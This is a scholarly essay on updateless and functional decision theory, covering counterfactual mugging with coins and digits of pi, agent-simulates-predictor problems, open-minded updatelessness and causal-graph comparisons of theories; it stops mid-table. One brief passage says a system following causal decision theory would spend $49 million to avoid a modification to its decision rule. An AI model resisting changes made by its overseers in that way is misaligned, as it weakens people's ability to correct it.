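Both programs describe the same physical events and give the same outcome for what S actually returns. They differ only in what would happen if S returned something else. A causal decision theorist would say the second program is right. Drescher thought Dai's was right but wanted to know why.

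Dai replied that S is the agent's own code, not a variable that someone can insert wherever they like. An actual agent would start with all possible world-programs and use its memories and perceptions to work out which one it is in. In the thought experiments, Omega has already given the agent enough evidence to trust Omega's description of the set-up.

A third contributor argued that the program is part of the problem statement and that Dai had only translated the English. If two faithful translations give different results, the contributor reasoned, the problem must be underspecified. Drescher answered that the problem specifies every physical fact but leaves out what would happen if the agent chose differently, which a decision theory is supposed to supply. He concluded that the solution was underspecified rather than the problem.

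Drescher has the stronger argument here. Dai's reply explains how an agent could discover which code the predictor examines, but the two programs would still differ if the agent knew everything about the predictor's machinery. Dai's original post has a more direct answer, that choosing the output of S also settles the output of any logically equivalent code. Under this rule, the rival program also recommends one-boxing once the agent realises that S and S1 always agree. But a causal decision theorist rejects this rule, so it cannot persuade her.

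The objection applies to only half of UDT. An agent who pays Omega must keep giving weight to heads after she has seen tails, and she must also treat Omega's prediction as depending on her choice. Under TDT, she treats the prediction as depending on her choice but updates on the coin. Under the causal version of Meacham's theory, she keeps the original probabilities but treats the prediction as depending on her choice only if her strategy can affect it. Drescher's question is only about this dependence.

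*Embedded Agency* raises a similar worry about decision problems in general. Anyone who describes one has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so they can imagine different agents in the same position. The agent herself, however, sees only what happens given the choice she actually makes.

In April 2010 Drescher proposed a problem in which UDT's definition of dependence costs the agent money. The agent is so powerful, and the predictor so simple, that she can calculate its prediction before she chooses. The prediction then looks to her like a fixed fact, so she takes both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves box B empty. An agent who could not do the calculation might have one-boxed and found the million. One contributor thought that such a predictor might as well be a rock, because its prediction did not depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that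 the prediction did not depend on the decision in UDT's sense, but said that UDT's definition was no reason to think this sense was the right one.

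## When the coin is replaced by a mathematical fact

Drescher's powerful agent finds an empty box because she can calculate what the predictor's program will output. That output is a mathematical fact, and such facts had been a problem for updateless decision theory almost from the start. In September 2009 Nesov proposed a variant of Counterfactual Mugging in which a distant digit of pi replaces the coin.

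Omega says it has just calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been even.

Most people would say that a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. But the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd, so the world in which payers collect their $10,000 contradicts arithmetic. Nesov still thought the coin and digit versions of the problem were essentially the same. If he was right, an agent who pays Omega in the coin version should sometimes give up money for the sake of an impossible world.

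### Even odds on a digit

Suppose the agent hears about the deal when she knows nothing about the digit and has no way to calculate it. She thinks odd and even equally likely, so committing herself to pay is worth $4,950 to her, as it was with the coin. Then somebody lends her a computer, and she finds that the digit is 8. CDT and EDT now recommend refusing, as they do once the coin has landed tails. UDT's recommendation depends on how good her computer is, because Dai's algorithm requires the agent to work out how each world-program would run. If she can't calculate the digit, she has to leave the probability that it is even at 50%, and she pays. If she can, she discovers while working through the world-program that the digit is even and that paying only loses her $100, so she refuses without having updated on any observation. An agent fast enough to have known the digit from the beginning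 was never uncertain about it, so she has no earlier state of mind from which to evaluate the deal.

The 50% figure is itself open to question. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a perfectly consistent agent could never be unsure about a digit of pi. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, observes that this demand clashes with ordinary judgements about who is rational. He develops a version of Bayesianism, the theory that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, that permits ignorance of logical facts and explains how to revise beliefs when one learns them. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that the agent must then give some probability to logically inconsistent possibilities. That drawback seems acceptable, since it would be odd to call someone irrational for accepting a bet at even odds on a digit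 she cannot calculate.

It also matters how Omega picked the digit. If Omega searched a table for an even digit, everyone who pays simply loses $100. If it chose the position at random, the choice could have gone differently, and the problem is an ordinary Counterfactual Mugging in which the random choice serves as the coin. In the difficult case, Omega would have used the 10,000th digit whether it was even or odd.

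### Working out what she would do in an impossible world

Omega also has a problem when the digit is odd. It must find out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even, but an agent who checks the digit will see that it is odd.

One reader of Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) suggested that the agent calculate the digit herself, then pay if it is odd and refuse if it is even. Suppose Omega tests her by telling a model of her that the digit is even. If the digit is really odd, the model calculates it, disregards what Omega said and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, she refuses and loses nothing. At even odds this policy is worth ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $0 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

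This does not fool Nesov's Omega, because Omega alters the agent's program before running it. Omega finds the step that calculates whether the digit is odd and replaces the result with "even". The altered program refuses to pay, so the agent gets no prize.

This works if the calculation is in one identifiable place, but knowledge of arithmetic is usually more spread out. One of Nesov's readers asked whether an agent who pays when Omega uses the 10,000th digit should also pay when Omega uses the fact that 0 is even. To decide on the prize, Omega would have to work out what she would do if 0 were odd. So much of her reasoning relies on elementary arithmetic that there is no obvious step to alter, and the answer would depend on arbitrary details of Omega's program.

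Slepnev took up another suggestion, which leaves the agent unaltered. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses". Omega could find the shortest proof of each statement and accept the statement with the shorter one. If the agent's program makes her pay whenever Omega asks, the first proof takes a few lines, while the second requires calculating thousands of digits of pi to reach the contradiction. Omega therefore counts her as a payer. If she pays only when she finds that the digit is odd, Omega counts her as a refuser, because a short proof from her program shows that she refuses if the digit is even.

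A reader objected that some digit of pi might have a very short proof of its parity, so an agent could miss the prize through no fault of her own. The reply was that a mathematical fact perhaps works as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. That would explain why the parity of the 10,000th digit is a better coin than the parity of 0. Whether a fact can serve as a coin would then depend on the agent, since a simple fact about a very complicated agent may take longer to prove than the parity of a digit.

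### Whether to ignore what one has calculated

Slepnev was responding to a puzzle from Dai, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Because of a certain digit of pi, the paperclip AI controls a universe that could yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been different, the staple AI would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. The staple AI asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed that whichever one got control should hand it over, since this would have made each one's expected output ten billion times larger. But the paperclip AI has already calculated the digit and knows that handing over the universe will get it no paperclips.

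Dai also had a more practical case in mind, in which several parties build an AI together. They could fix the weight of each party's wishes now, or let the AI work out the weights later, when it knows more about what is possible. Weights fixed now will probably be wrong. If they wait, one party may lose out on a bargain that everyone would have accepted before knowing more.

Slepnev argues for paying by supposing that an AI must write a program that will face Omega in its place. The AI can't calculate the digit of pi, but the program will be able to, and the AI will collect whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all will accept, so it writes a program that pays even after proving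 that the digit is even.

If the AI's own decision theory would refuse to pay in the program's position, then the theory recommends building a successor that doesn't follow it. Slepnev thought that avoiding this seems to require an unchanging "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that keeps guiding the agent's policy after it learns which statements are true. He found this startling because the agent would have to keep paying even when the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, and he asked whether anyone could see a way to avoid that conclusion.

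*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restates the tension. An agent that finds the digit obvious should refuse to pay Omega, yet a less capable agent would want to write a successor that pays. The notes suggest that an agent should inherit its logical prior from creators who could not calculate the digit. The agent should then pay Omega, but it should calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet on it.

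The two halves of this advice are consistent. Suppose a stranger lets the agent bet on whether the digit is odd or even, and she wins $100 if she is right and loses $100 if she is wrong. If she guesses, she gains nothing on average. If she calculates the digit first, she wins $100 whatever it is, so even an agent who decides by a 50% prior will choose a policy of calculating. Against Omega she chooses differently because what she does if the digit is even affects what she would receive if it were odd. An updateless agent can therefore learn the digit, as long as it doesn't change her answer to Omega.

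One of Slepnev's readers argued that she should refuse, because an agent learns different kinds of things from calculation and observation. When she sees that a coin has landed tails, she learns which of the possible worlds she is in, but her list of possible worlds stays the same. Calculating a digit shows her that some worlds on the list were never possible. UDT evaluates policies by how they do across the list, so finding a mistake in the list gives her a reason to evaluate them again.

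Another reader doubted that ignorance about the world and ignorance of mathematics are so different. Suppose a fact about the world is locked in a safe, and solving a mathematical problem gives you the combination. Not knowing what is in the safe is then ignorance of mathematics as well as ordinary ignorance about the world.

The example makes it hard to draw a sharp line, but it doesn't show that anyone should pay. Slepnev's argument has the same limitation as other arguments from precommitment. It gives the weaker AI an excellent reason to write a program that pays, but once the program has calculated the digit, the argument gives it no reason to follow a policy chosen by an author who didn't know the digit.

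### When more computing power leaves an agent poorer

Drescher's problem, usually called "agent simulates predictor", gives an agent a reason unrelated to impossible worlds for disregarding a calculation. It uses the boxes from Newcomb's original problem. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail, but it knows that she follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, so it can foresee that she will two-box. She gets $1,000, while an agent with a slower computer could have received $1,000,000.

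The same thing can happen without a predictor. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game, also devised by Slepnev, between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent works out what the human will write, then writes the largest number that keeps the total within 10. A human who understands this writes 9, so the agent writes 1. If the agent could not simulate anyone, the human might well have written 5.

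Slepnev also built a formal version of Drescher's problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and has time to search through very long proofs. The predictor has less time but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which are enough to prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent can work out what the predictor will predict, but she cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so she cannot prove that its predictions about her will be correct. She two-boxes, and the predictor proves in advance that she will.

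If the two sides swap axioms and computing time, the result reverses. The agent can no longer simulate the predictor, but she can prove that whatever it proves about her will be true. She concludes that she will find the million if she one-boxes, so she one-boxes and finds it. Her difficulty in the first version was therefore partly a lack of trust in the predictor's reasoning. One reader thought that two-boxing might be right for an agent who cannot be sure that the predictor reasons consistently. That may excuse her two-boxing in the first version, but she still ends up $999,000 poorer than the agent with less computing power.

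She would avoid the loss if she adopted a policy of one-boxing whatever the simulation showed, and if the predictor could tell that she had. But she would have to adopt it before the simulation could influence her.

### How early to choose

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that chooses a policy after a short, fixed period of thought and then thinks for longer about what to do. The policy can be to wait, if that seems best given the agent's early beliefs.

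Whether she pays then depends on what she believes when the period ends. If it ends too early, her beliefs may be badly wrong. Logical induction, the best available method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, becomes more reliable as it runs, but it guarantees almost nothing about its early probabilities, as Demski explains in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An agent that initially gave an odd digit a probability of 0.5% would adopt a policy of refusing Omega, because by that estimate paying is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50. If the period ends too late, she already knows the digit and refuses for that reason.

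There may not be a good moment in between. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to build a prior that is uncertain about digits of pi, using a prediction method that favours simple patterns. The digits look random, but a short program generates them, so a powerful version of the method predicts them confidently even without information linking the sequence to pi. The method is used because it finds patterns well, but this same ability removes the uncertainty that the agent needs.

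By 2019 Demski had come to doubt that UDT was right even in spirit. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which UDT was supposed to avoid. He still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary facts, but being updateless about mathematical facts did not seem to make sense. He was uncomfortable with this conclusion because he suspected that the two kinds of fact cannot be cleanly separated.

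Demski also worried that when several updateless agents meet, they would be in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each would like to fix its policy first so that the others have to respond to it, which gives each a reason to choose before it has learned much about the others.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider what an agent should do if she makes a commitment and then thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her. Their example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her opponent predicts her policy and responds to it. She commits to never swerving, because an opponent who foresees this will swerve.

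Alice's opponent keeps going, and only then does she realize that some opponents might be crazy and never swerve. If the chance of meeting one is c, the policy of never swerving is worth −10c and the policy of swerving when her opponent keeps going is worth −1, so swerving is better if c is above 1/10. An open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the outset if she had thought of them, and then follows the policy that would have been best. If Alice is open-minded and her answer is ½, she swerves.

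Alice is correcting her prior here, not conditioning on the fact that her opponent kept going. But a sane opponent who knows how she thinks can manipulate her. He can keep going to make her consider crazy opponents, and she will get −1 where a more stubborn Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues accept this weakness because the stubborn Alice will crash into anyone who really is crazy. They leave mathematical uncertainty for later work.

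Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that a prior can need correcting even when the agent has discovered no new possibilities. In his first example, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought her $10,000 every week. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000 and received nothing, but by the original probabilities her policy is still worth $495,000, so under UDT she keeps paying forever. Demski expects many people who would pay the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth, and even more foolish if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

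His second example works like No-mega. The agent's prior assigns a 50% chance that she lives in Lizard World, where lizards reward people whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would. She has known all her life that she lives on Earth, but under UDT the lizards' reward still counts. If it is worth more than $4,950 to her, she should refuse to pay Omega. Lowering the probability of Lizard World to one in a million only raises the reward needed to about $5 billion. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in, and a broad prior will include many worlds like Lizard World.

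Demski considers a compromise in which the agent follows UDT but eventually updates on every fact. Suppose her prior lags a year behind what she knows. If Omega asked her for $100 every week over the same coin toss, she would pay for 52 weeks, $5,200 in all, and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, she would keep paying, because her prior would not yet include the latest toss. She might likewise pay when the request depends on a digit of pi she has just calculated, but refuse when it depends on whether 0 is even, which she has known since childhood.

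One objection is that an agent who can see that she will stop paying after a year has a reason to change herself now so that she keeps paying. Demski answers that this reason is only as good as the prior behind it, and that nobody has proved that agents following UDT would choose to keep following it. He imagines that we want to program an AI to use UDT with a human prior, but have two candidates for that prior and cannot tell which is ours. If using the wrong one would lead to catastrophe, we would want the AI to find out which was right and act on the answer, rather than stay committed to a policy based on even odds between them. He thinks people are in much the same position because they are still working out which prior to endorse.

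In the discussion of Demski's essay, one of the originators of the 2023 proposal said they had meant the prior to change only when an agent thinks of new possibilities or reflects on how priors should be set. On that view, a hundredth visit from Omega about the same coin does not in itself give the agent a reason to stop paying. Demski's compromise would make her stop, but he does not claim that rationality requires it. He thinks some condition must separate the facts an agent should update on from those she should not, but he has not yet found it.

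## Functional decision theory and the visible million

Demski was looking for a criterion to separate the facts an agent should update on from those she should not. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) has no such criterion, because its formula never conditions on what the agent observes. Her observations only determine which part of her reasoning she evaluates. The formula is also similar enough to CDT's that comparing them shows exactly where the two theories differ over the visible million.

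### What depends on a decision

FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Like Yudkowsky in his account of TDT, they illustrate it with two calculators working on the same sum, here 6288 + 1048 = 7336. The calculators don't need a shared history to agree, since one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would also show 7336. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a later paper on FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, attributes this kind of agreement to logic rather than causation.

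Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down whatever the Paris calculator shows would have written a different number if the display had been different.

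An accurate predictor's forecast depends in this way on the agent's decision function, but in Nozick's story of the scholar and the baseball player, the man's gene does not depend on his. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem and recommends that the man become a scholar if he wants to. CDT gives the same career advice but recommends taking both boxes. The simplest form of EDT recommends one-boxing and a career in baseball.

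### From the act to the function

Both CDT and FDT can use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In these graphs, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, an agent sets it to that value, follows the arrows leading out of it, recalculates whatever they reach, and leaves everything else unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as "do". For example, moving a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand does not cause a storm, because the arrow runs from the weather to the needle.

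Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, P her probabilities and G her graph. CDT recommends the act a that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x),

where E stands for expected value. FDT recommends the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

CDT sets the agent's physical act, while FDT sets the output of her decision function for the input x. FDT's graph therefore needs arrows from that output to everything that depends on it, including the predictor's model of her. CDT also conditions on the observation. FDT uses the observation only to choose which variable to set, so an agent who sees a full box sets a different variable from one who sees an empty box.

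FDT's formula refers to FDT itself, but this is harmless. The agent can work out the consequences of each output before she knows which she will give. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene also shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

Setting a different variable also changes what counts as dominance. Causal decision theorists argue that two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the act but holds fixed the function that produces it. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the agent instead holds fixed the link between her function and the prediction, one-boxing is no longer dominated. They conclude that every theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance cannot settle which theory is right. A causal decision theorist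 can accept this and still think that her version matters when the money is already in the box.

### The calculation for a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. Her graph for the transparent Newcomb problem has one variable for what her decision function returns when box B is full and another for what it returns when box B is empty. The predictor's forecast depends only on the first variable. The forecast determines what is in the box, so it also determines which of the two outputs Fiona acts on.

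Suppose she sees a full box. She sets the first variable to each of her options in turn. Let q be the chance that she would two-box if box B were empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, the options are worth:

- One-boxing at a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two-boxing at a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing is better by $979,990 − $980q, so Fiona doesn't need to know what she would do at an empty box. When q is 1, the totals match those of the corresponding policies under UDT.

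The paper misprints the second total as "$110,00 + q · $990". A more confusing error is that the expression Fiona maximises includes her observation that the box is full. If she set her decision function's output and then conditioned on that observation, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she would take both boxes. The paper's calculation leaves the observation out, as FDT's general formula does, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the same passage that Fiona does not condition on what she sees.

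Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, objects to this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The agent sees the million and knows it is there, yet FDT treats this knowledge as irrelevant. He also notes that FDT can evaluate an act using only situations in which nobody performs it. The visible million comes close to this, because when Fiona supposes that her function returns "two-box" for a full box, she imagines herself looking at an empty box 99 times out of 100.

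Schwarz recommends that defenders of FDT drop claims about what would happen if the agent took both boxes, and discuss only what would happen if her function had a different output. This would make the theory clearer, but a two-boxer could still reject it. She can agree that box B would probably have been empty if her function had a different output, but deny that this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind now that the box is full.

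### What the formula implies for Omega's request

The 2017 paper does not discuss Counterfactual Mugging, but we can apply its formula to the problem. An agent who hears "tails" chooses what her decision function outputs for the input "tails". Omega's prediction depends on that output, but the coin flip does not. If P still gives heads a probability of one half and Omega never errs, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so she pays. If she first conditions P on tails, paying only loses her $100, so she refuses.

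A theory can therefore, like TDT, recommend one-boxing when the million is visible but not recommend paying Omega in counterfactual mugging. FDT recommends paying only if heads keeps its original probability in the agent's model.

The formula preserves that probability, because x enters it only as an input to the decision function. The surrounding discussion is less clear, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe all three theories together and allow the agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far". An agent who used such a model in FDT's formula would refuse to pay.

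In two footnotes, the authors add that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in Dai's repaired algorithm. As far as they can tell, this makes a difference only in problems with several agents, such as Dai's case of two copies that must answer differently. It makes no difference in Counterfactual Mugging, where the agent has a choice only on tails. Choosing a policy also does not guarantee that she pays, because if she conditions on tails before comparing policies, she will choose a policy of refusing.

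The paper's treatment of blackmail is better evidence of what its authors intend. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing both her and the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. The expected losses are:

- Paying: $1,000
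- Refusing: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

FDT recommends refusing, even to an agent who is holding the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. The agent then loses $1,000,000 when she could have lost $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result explicitly. (They say that Fiona would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a misprint for something like 0.11%, since paying is better only above 0.1%.)

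The blackmailer's error has the same role here as the coin in Counterfactual Mugging. The agent knows that the error has happened, but she chooses as if it still had only a 0.09% chance of happening. Someone who will give up $999,000 for this reason has little reason to refuse Omega $100.

### Paying not to look

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing when the million is visible, partly by appealing to precommitment and to the money that one-boxers make. They also argue that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to leave her worse off, yet an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B is full.

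Under Drescher's rule, which they use, a blindfold would not help her, because the predictor would still forecast that she would take both boxes if she saw the million. She would pay for a blindfold only if the predictor forecast what she would do while wearing it, as in the earlier offer to open box B.

The principle about information has a well-known proof, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967. Suppose an agent can either act now or first learn the answer e to some question. If she acts now, she must choose one act to cover every possible answer. If she waits, she can choose the best act for each answer, and nothing stops her from choosing the same act every time. Waiting therefore cannot be worse on average:

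Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e),

where each maximum is over the available acts a, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of a given the answer e.

In a blog post on counterexamples to Good's theorem, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". The inequality uses the same probabilities P(e) on both sides, so it assumes that looking is not evidence about the answer. That assumption fails in the blindfold case for an evidential decision theorist. For her, the chance that box B is full is 99% if she keeps the blindfold on, because she will then one-box, and 1% if she takes it off.

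Information can also be worth avoiding in ordinary life. A courier carrying a locked case may be safer if she doesn't know the combination and potential robbers know that she doesn't. Her ignorance protects her by deterring the robbers, whereas an evidential decision theorist would pay for the blindfold even after the predictor had left and looking could no longer affect the box. A causal decision theorist considers this superstition, but an evidential decision theorist sees it as the same reasoning that leads her to one-box in the original problem, so she has no new reason to abandon it.

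The argument also does not count against CDT. After the prediction, a causal decision theorist will take both boxes whether she looks or not, so she would pay nothing to avoid looking. FDT cannot guarantee that information is never harmful. If a predictor gave $1,000,000 only to people who would refuse to look inside a box, an FDT agent would refuse to look, and would pay to be able to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not object, since they write that they would plausibly endorse self-blinding if it brought more utility, and that their other two arguments get their force from the argument from utility.

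### Two changes to causal decision theory

FDT differs from CDT both in ignoring observations and in what it treats as depending on the agent's choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate these two changes. In their graphs, each variable has another variable that governs it. The agent's decision D, for example, has a decision rule R, which determines how she responds to whatever she observes. With U for utility, the theories maximise:

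- EDT: E(U | D = d, observation)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observation)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an arrow runs from R to the prediction, because the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box. Another runs from the prediction to D, because the agent sees whether the box is full before she chooses. No arrow runs from D to the prediction, so setting D cannot change it. Setting R can change it, unless the agent conditions on the full box, which would hold the prediction fixed. To act as she would have precommitted to act, she must evaluate her rule, R, and ignore her observation.

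MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories, made by combining three ways of evaluating a choice with updating or not updating. Their third test is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code:

| Theory | Original Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
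| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

The three theories that recommend leaving the $1,000 when the million is visible are all updateless. Updateless CDT is one of them and uses ordinary physical causation, so the recommendation doesn't depend on FDT's unusual notion of causation. That notion does matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Physically altering one agent's rule does not alter her twin's, so updateless CDT recommends defecting. FDT recommends cooperating because it treats both rules as results of the same code.

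The result for updateless CDT depends on how the predictor gets its information. MacDermott and colleagues assume that the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which it does not. A researcher obtains an AI system's original source code and uses it to predict whether the system would pay him $100 million to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost it $150 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the system would pay. The system cannot alter his copy of the code by changing its own rule afterwards, so even updateless CDT recommends paying. Under some assumptions, a system that follows CDT would spend $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse to pay the researcher.

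If the predictor in the transparent problem had based its prediction on an old copy of the agent, updateless CDT would disagree with FDT, just as the causal version of Meacham's theory disagrees with UDT about predictions made before the agent was born.

Updateless CDT does have a practical advantage, because an experimenter could in principle obtain the information it requires by randomly assigning decision rules to people and recording how they fare. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a similar idea to compare theories, imagining an intervention that imposes one theory on a whole population through education or policy. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is his own "personal decision theory", under which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

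### Finding the dependencies

No experiment of this kind would tell an FDT agent everything she needs to know. An experimenter can give people different rules but cannot change what a mathematical function returns. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover what depends on her decision function, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's "epistemic problem". Yudkowsky and Soares's formula takes the graph of these dependencies as given, and they call the lack of a method for finding them perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

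The graph for the visible million is easy to draw because we are told that the predictor forecasts the agent's choice. It would be much harder to draw for an agent who could describe the world only in terms of molecules. She would have to recognise her own algorithm in other physical systems, perhaps in an unfamiliar programming language. Soares and Fallenstein also mention an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The agent would miss this dependence if she looked only for exact copies of her algorithm. Even a calculator that always shows one more than the correct sum is hard to classify, since one could describe it as a faulty adder or as a perfect calculator of a different function.

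If Fiona's function returns "one-box" for a full box, it is also logically impossible for it to return "two-box" for that input. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, they accept whatever they can derive from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million. He also finds it unclear what else should change under the supposition. If FDT's output for other problems changed too, the agent might reject an option here because of its effects elsewhere.

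Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison is fair for an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do, but it fits Fiona less well, because she can be almost certain that she will one-box and must still consider what would follow if her function returned "two-box".

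To avoid drawing a graph, Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that uses proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure is evaluating a program that always chooses Low. It can prove that the program does not choose Medium. Since anything follows from a falsehood, it can also prove that if the program chooses Medium, the outcome is worth 3. So it may identify Medium as the best policy, although High is better. The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choice, but it still needs proofs of definite outcomes, which are often unavailable when chance is involved.

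MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only statistics about how agents following different rules have fared, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

Schwarz also suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A." This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They replied that the predictor predicts her actual function, so she would also have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved differently. This reply is good when the predictor has worked from an old copy, which would stay the same even if she were now a different kind of agent. It is weaker when the predictor has examined the agent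 herself, because a different kind of agent would have caused a different prediction. She can then evaluate one-boxing when the million is visible without supposing anything impossible, although she must still set aside the fact that she can see it.

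## Whether the agents who end up richer chose rationally

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by pointing to how well its followers do. In Transparent Newcomb, agents who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million do end up far richer on average than agents who would take it. Causal decision theorists have faced this kind of argument since the 1970s, and their answer is still available when both boxes are transparent. Evidential decision theorists used to make the argument themselves, but in this case they need an answer to it too.

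### A taunt that catches both standard theories

As Lewis tells it, one-boxers in Newcomb's original problem taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Gibbard and Harper gave the standard reply in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. If someone predicts behaviour very well and pays people for expected irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis agreed, but preferred "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before anyone chooses. On this view two-boxers never turned down a million, because it wasn't there when they chose.

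The reply is easy to overstate. Greene points out that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever the motive, rather than irrationality as such. He thinks causal decision theorists should accept that rational people end up poorer in this problem, without suggesting that the predictor has something against them.

Lewis regretted that he could not force an evidential decision theorist to accept the reply. He imagined a predictor that instead announces a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, the agent expects a million from one-boxing and nothing from two-boxing, so one-boxing is rational by EDT's standard. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing, so the announcement contradicts itself. EDT's followers can therefore deny that a predictor could openly reward what they consider irrational, and Lewis called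 the dispute a standoff.

Transparent boxes remove this defence. Lewis's contradiction arises only if the agent thinks the million is more likely given one choice than the other, but an agent who sees a full box is sure of the million either way. Under EDT she should therefore take both boxes. Yet the predictor fills the box almost only for people who would take just that box, which is irrational by EDT's standard. Greene concludes that causal and evidential decision theorists both tend to end up poor here, and that followers of some third theory could taunt them both.

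### Whom to compare with whom

An evidential decision theorist can reply that the relevant comparison is with other people who see what she sees. With a 99% accurate predictor that follows Drescher's rule, the average winnings are as follows, assuming that everyone takes the $1,000 when box B is empty:

| What the agent does at a full box | Those who see a full box | Those who see an empty box | Everyone |
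|---|---|---|---|
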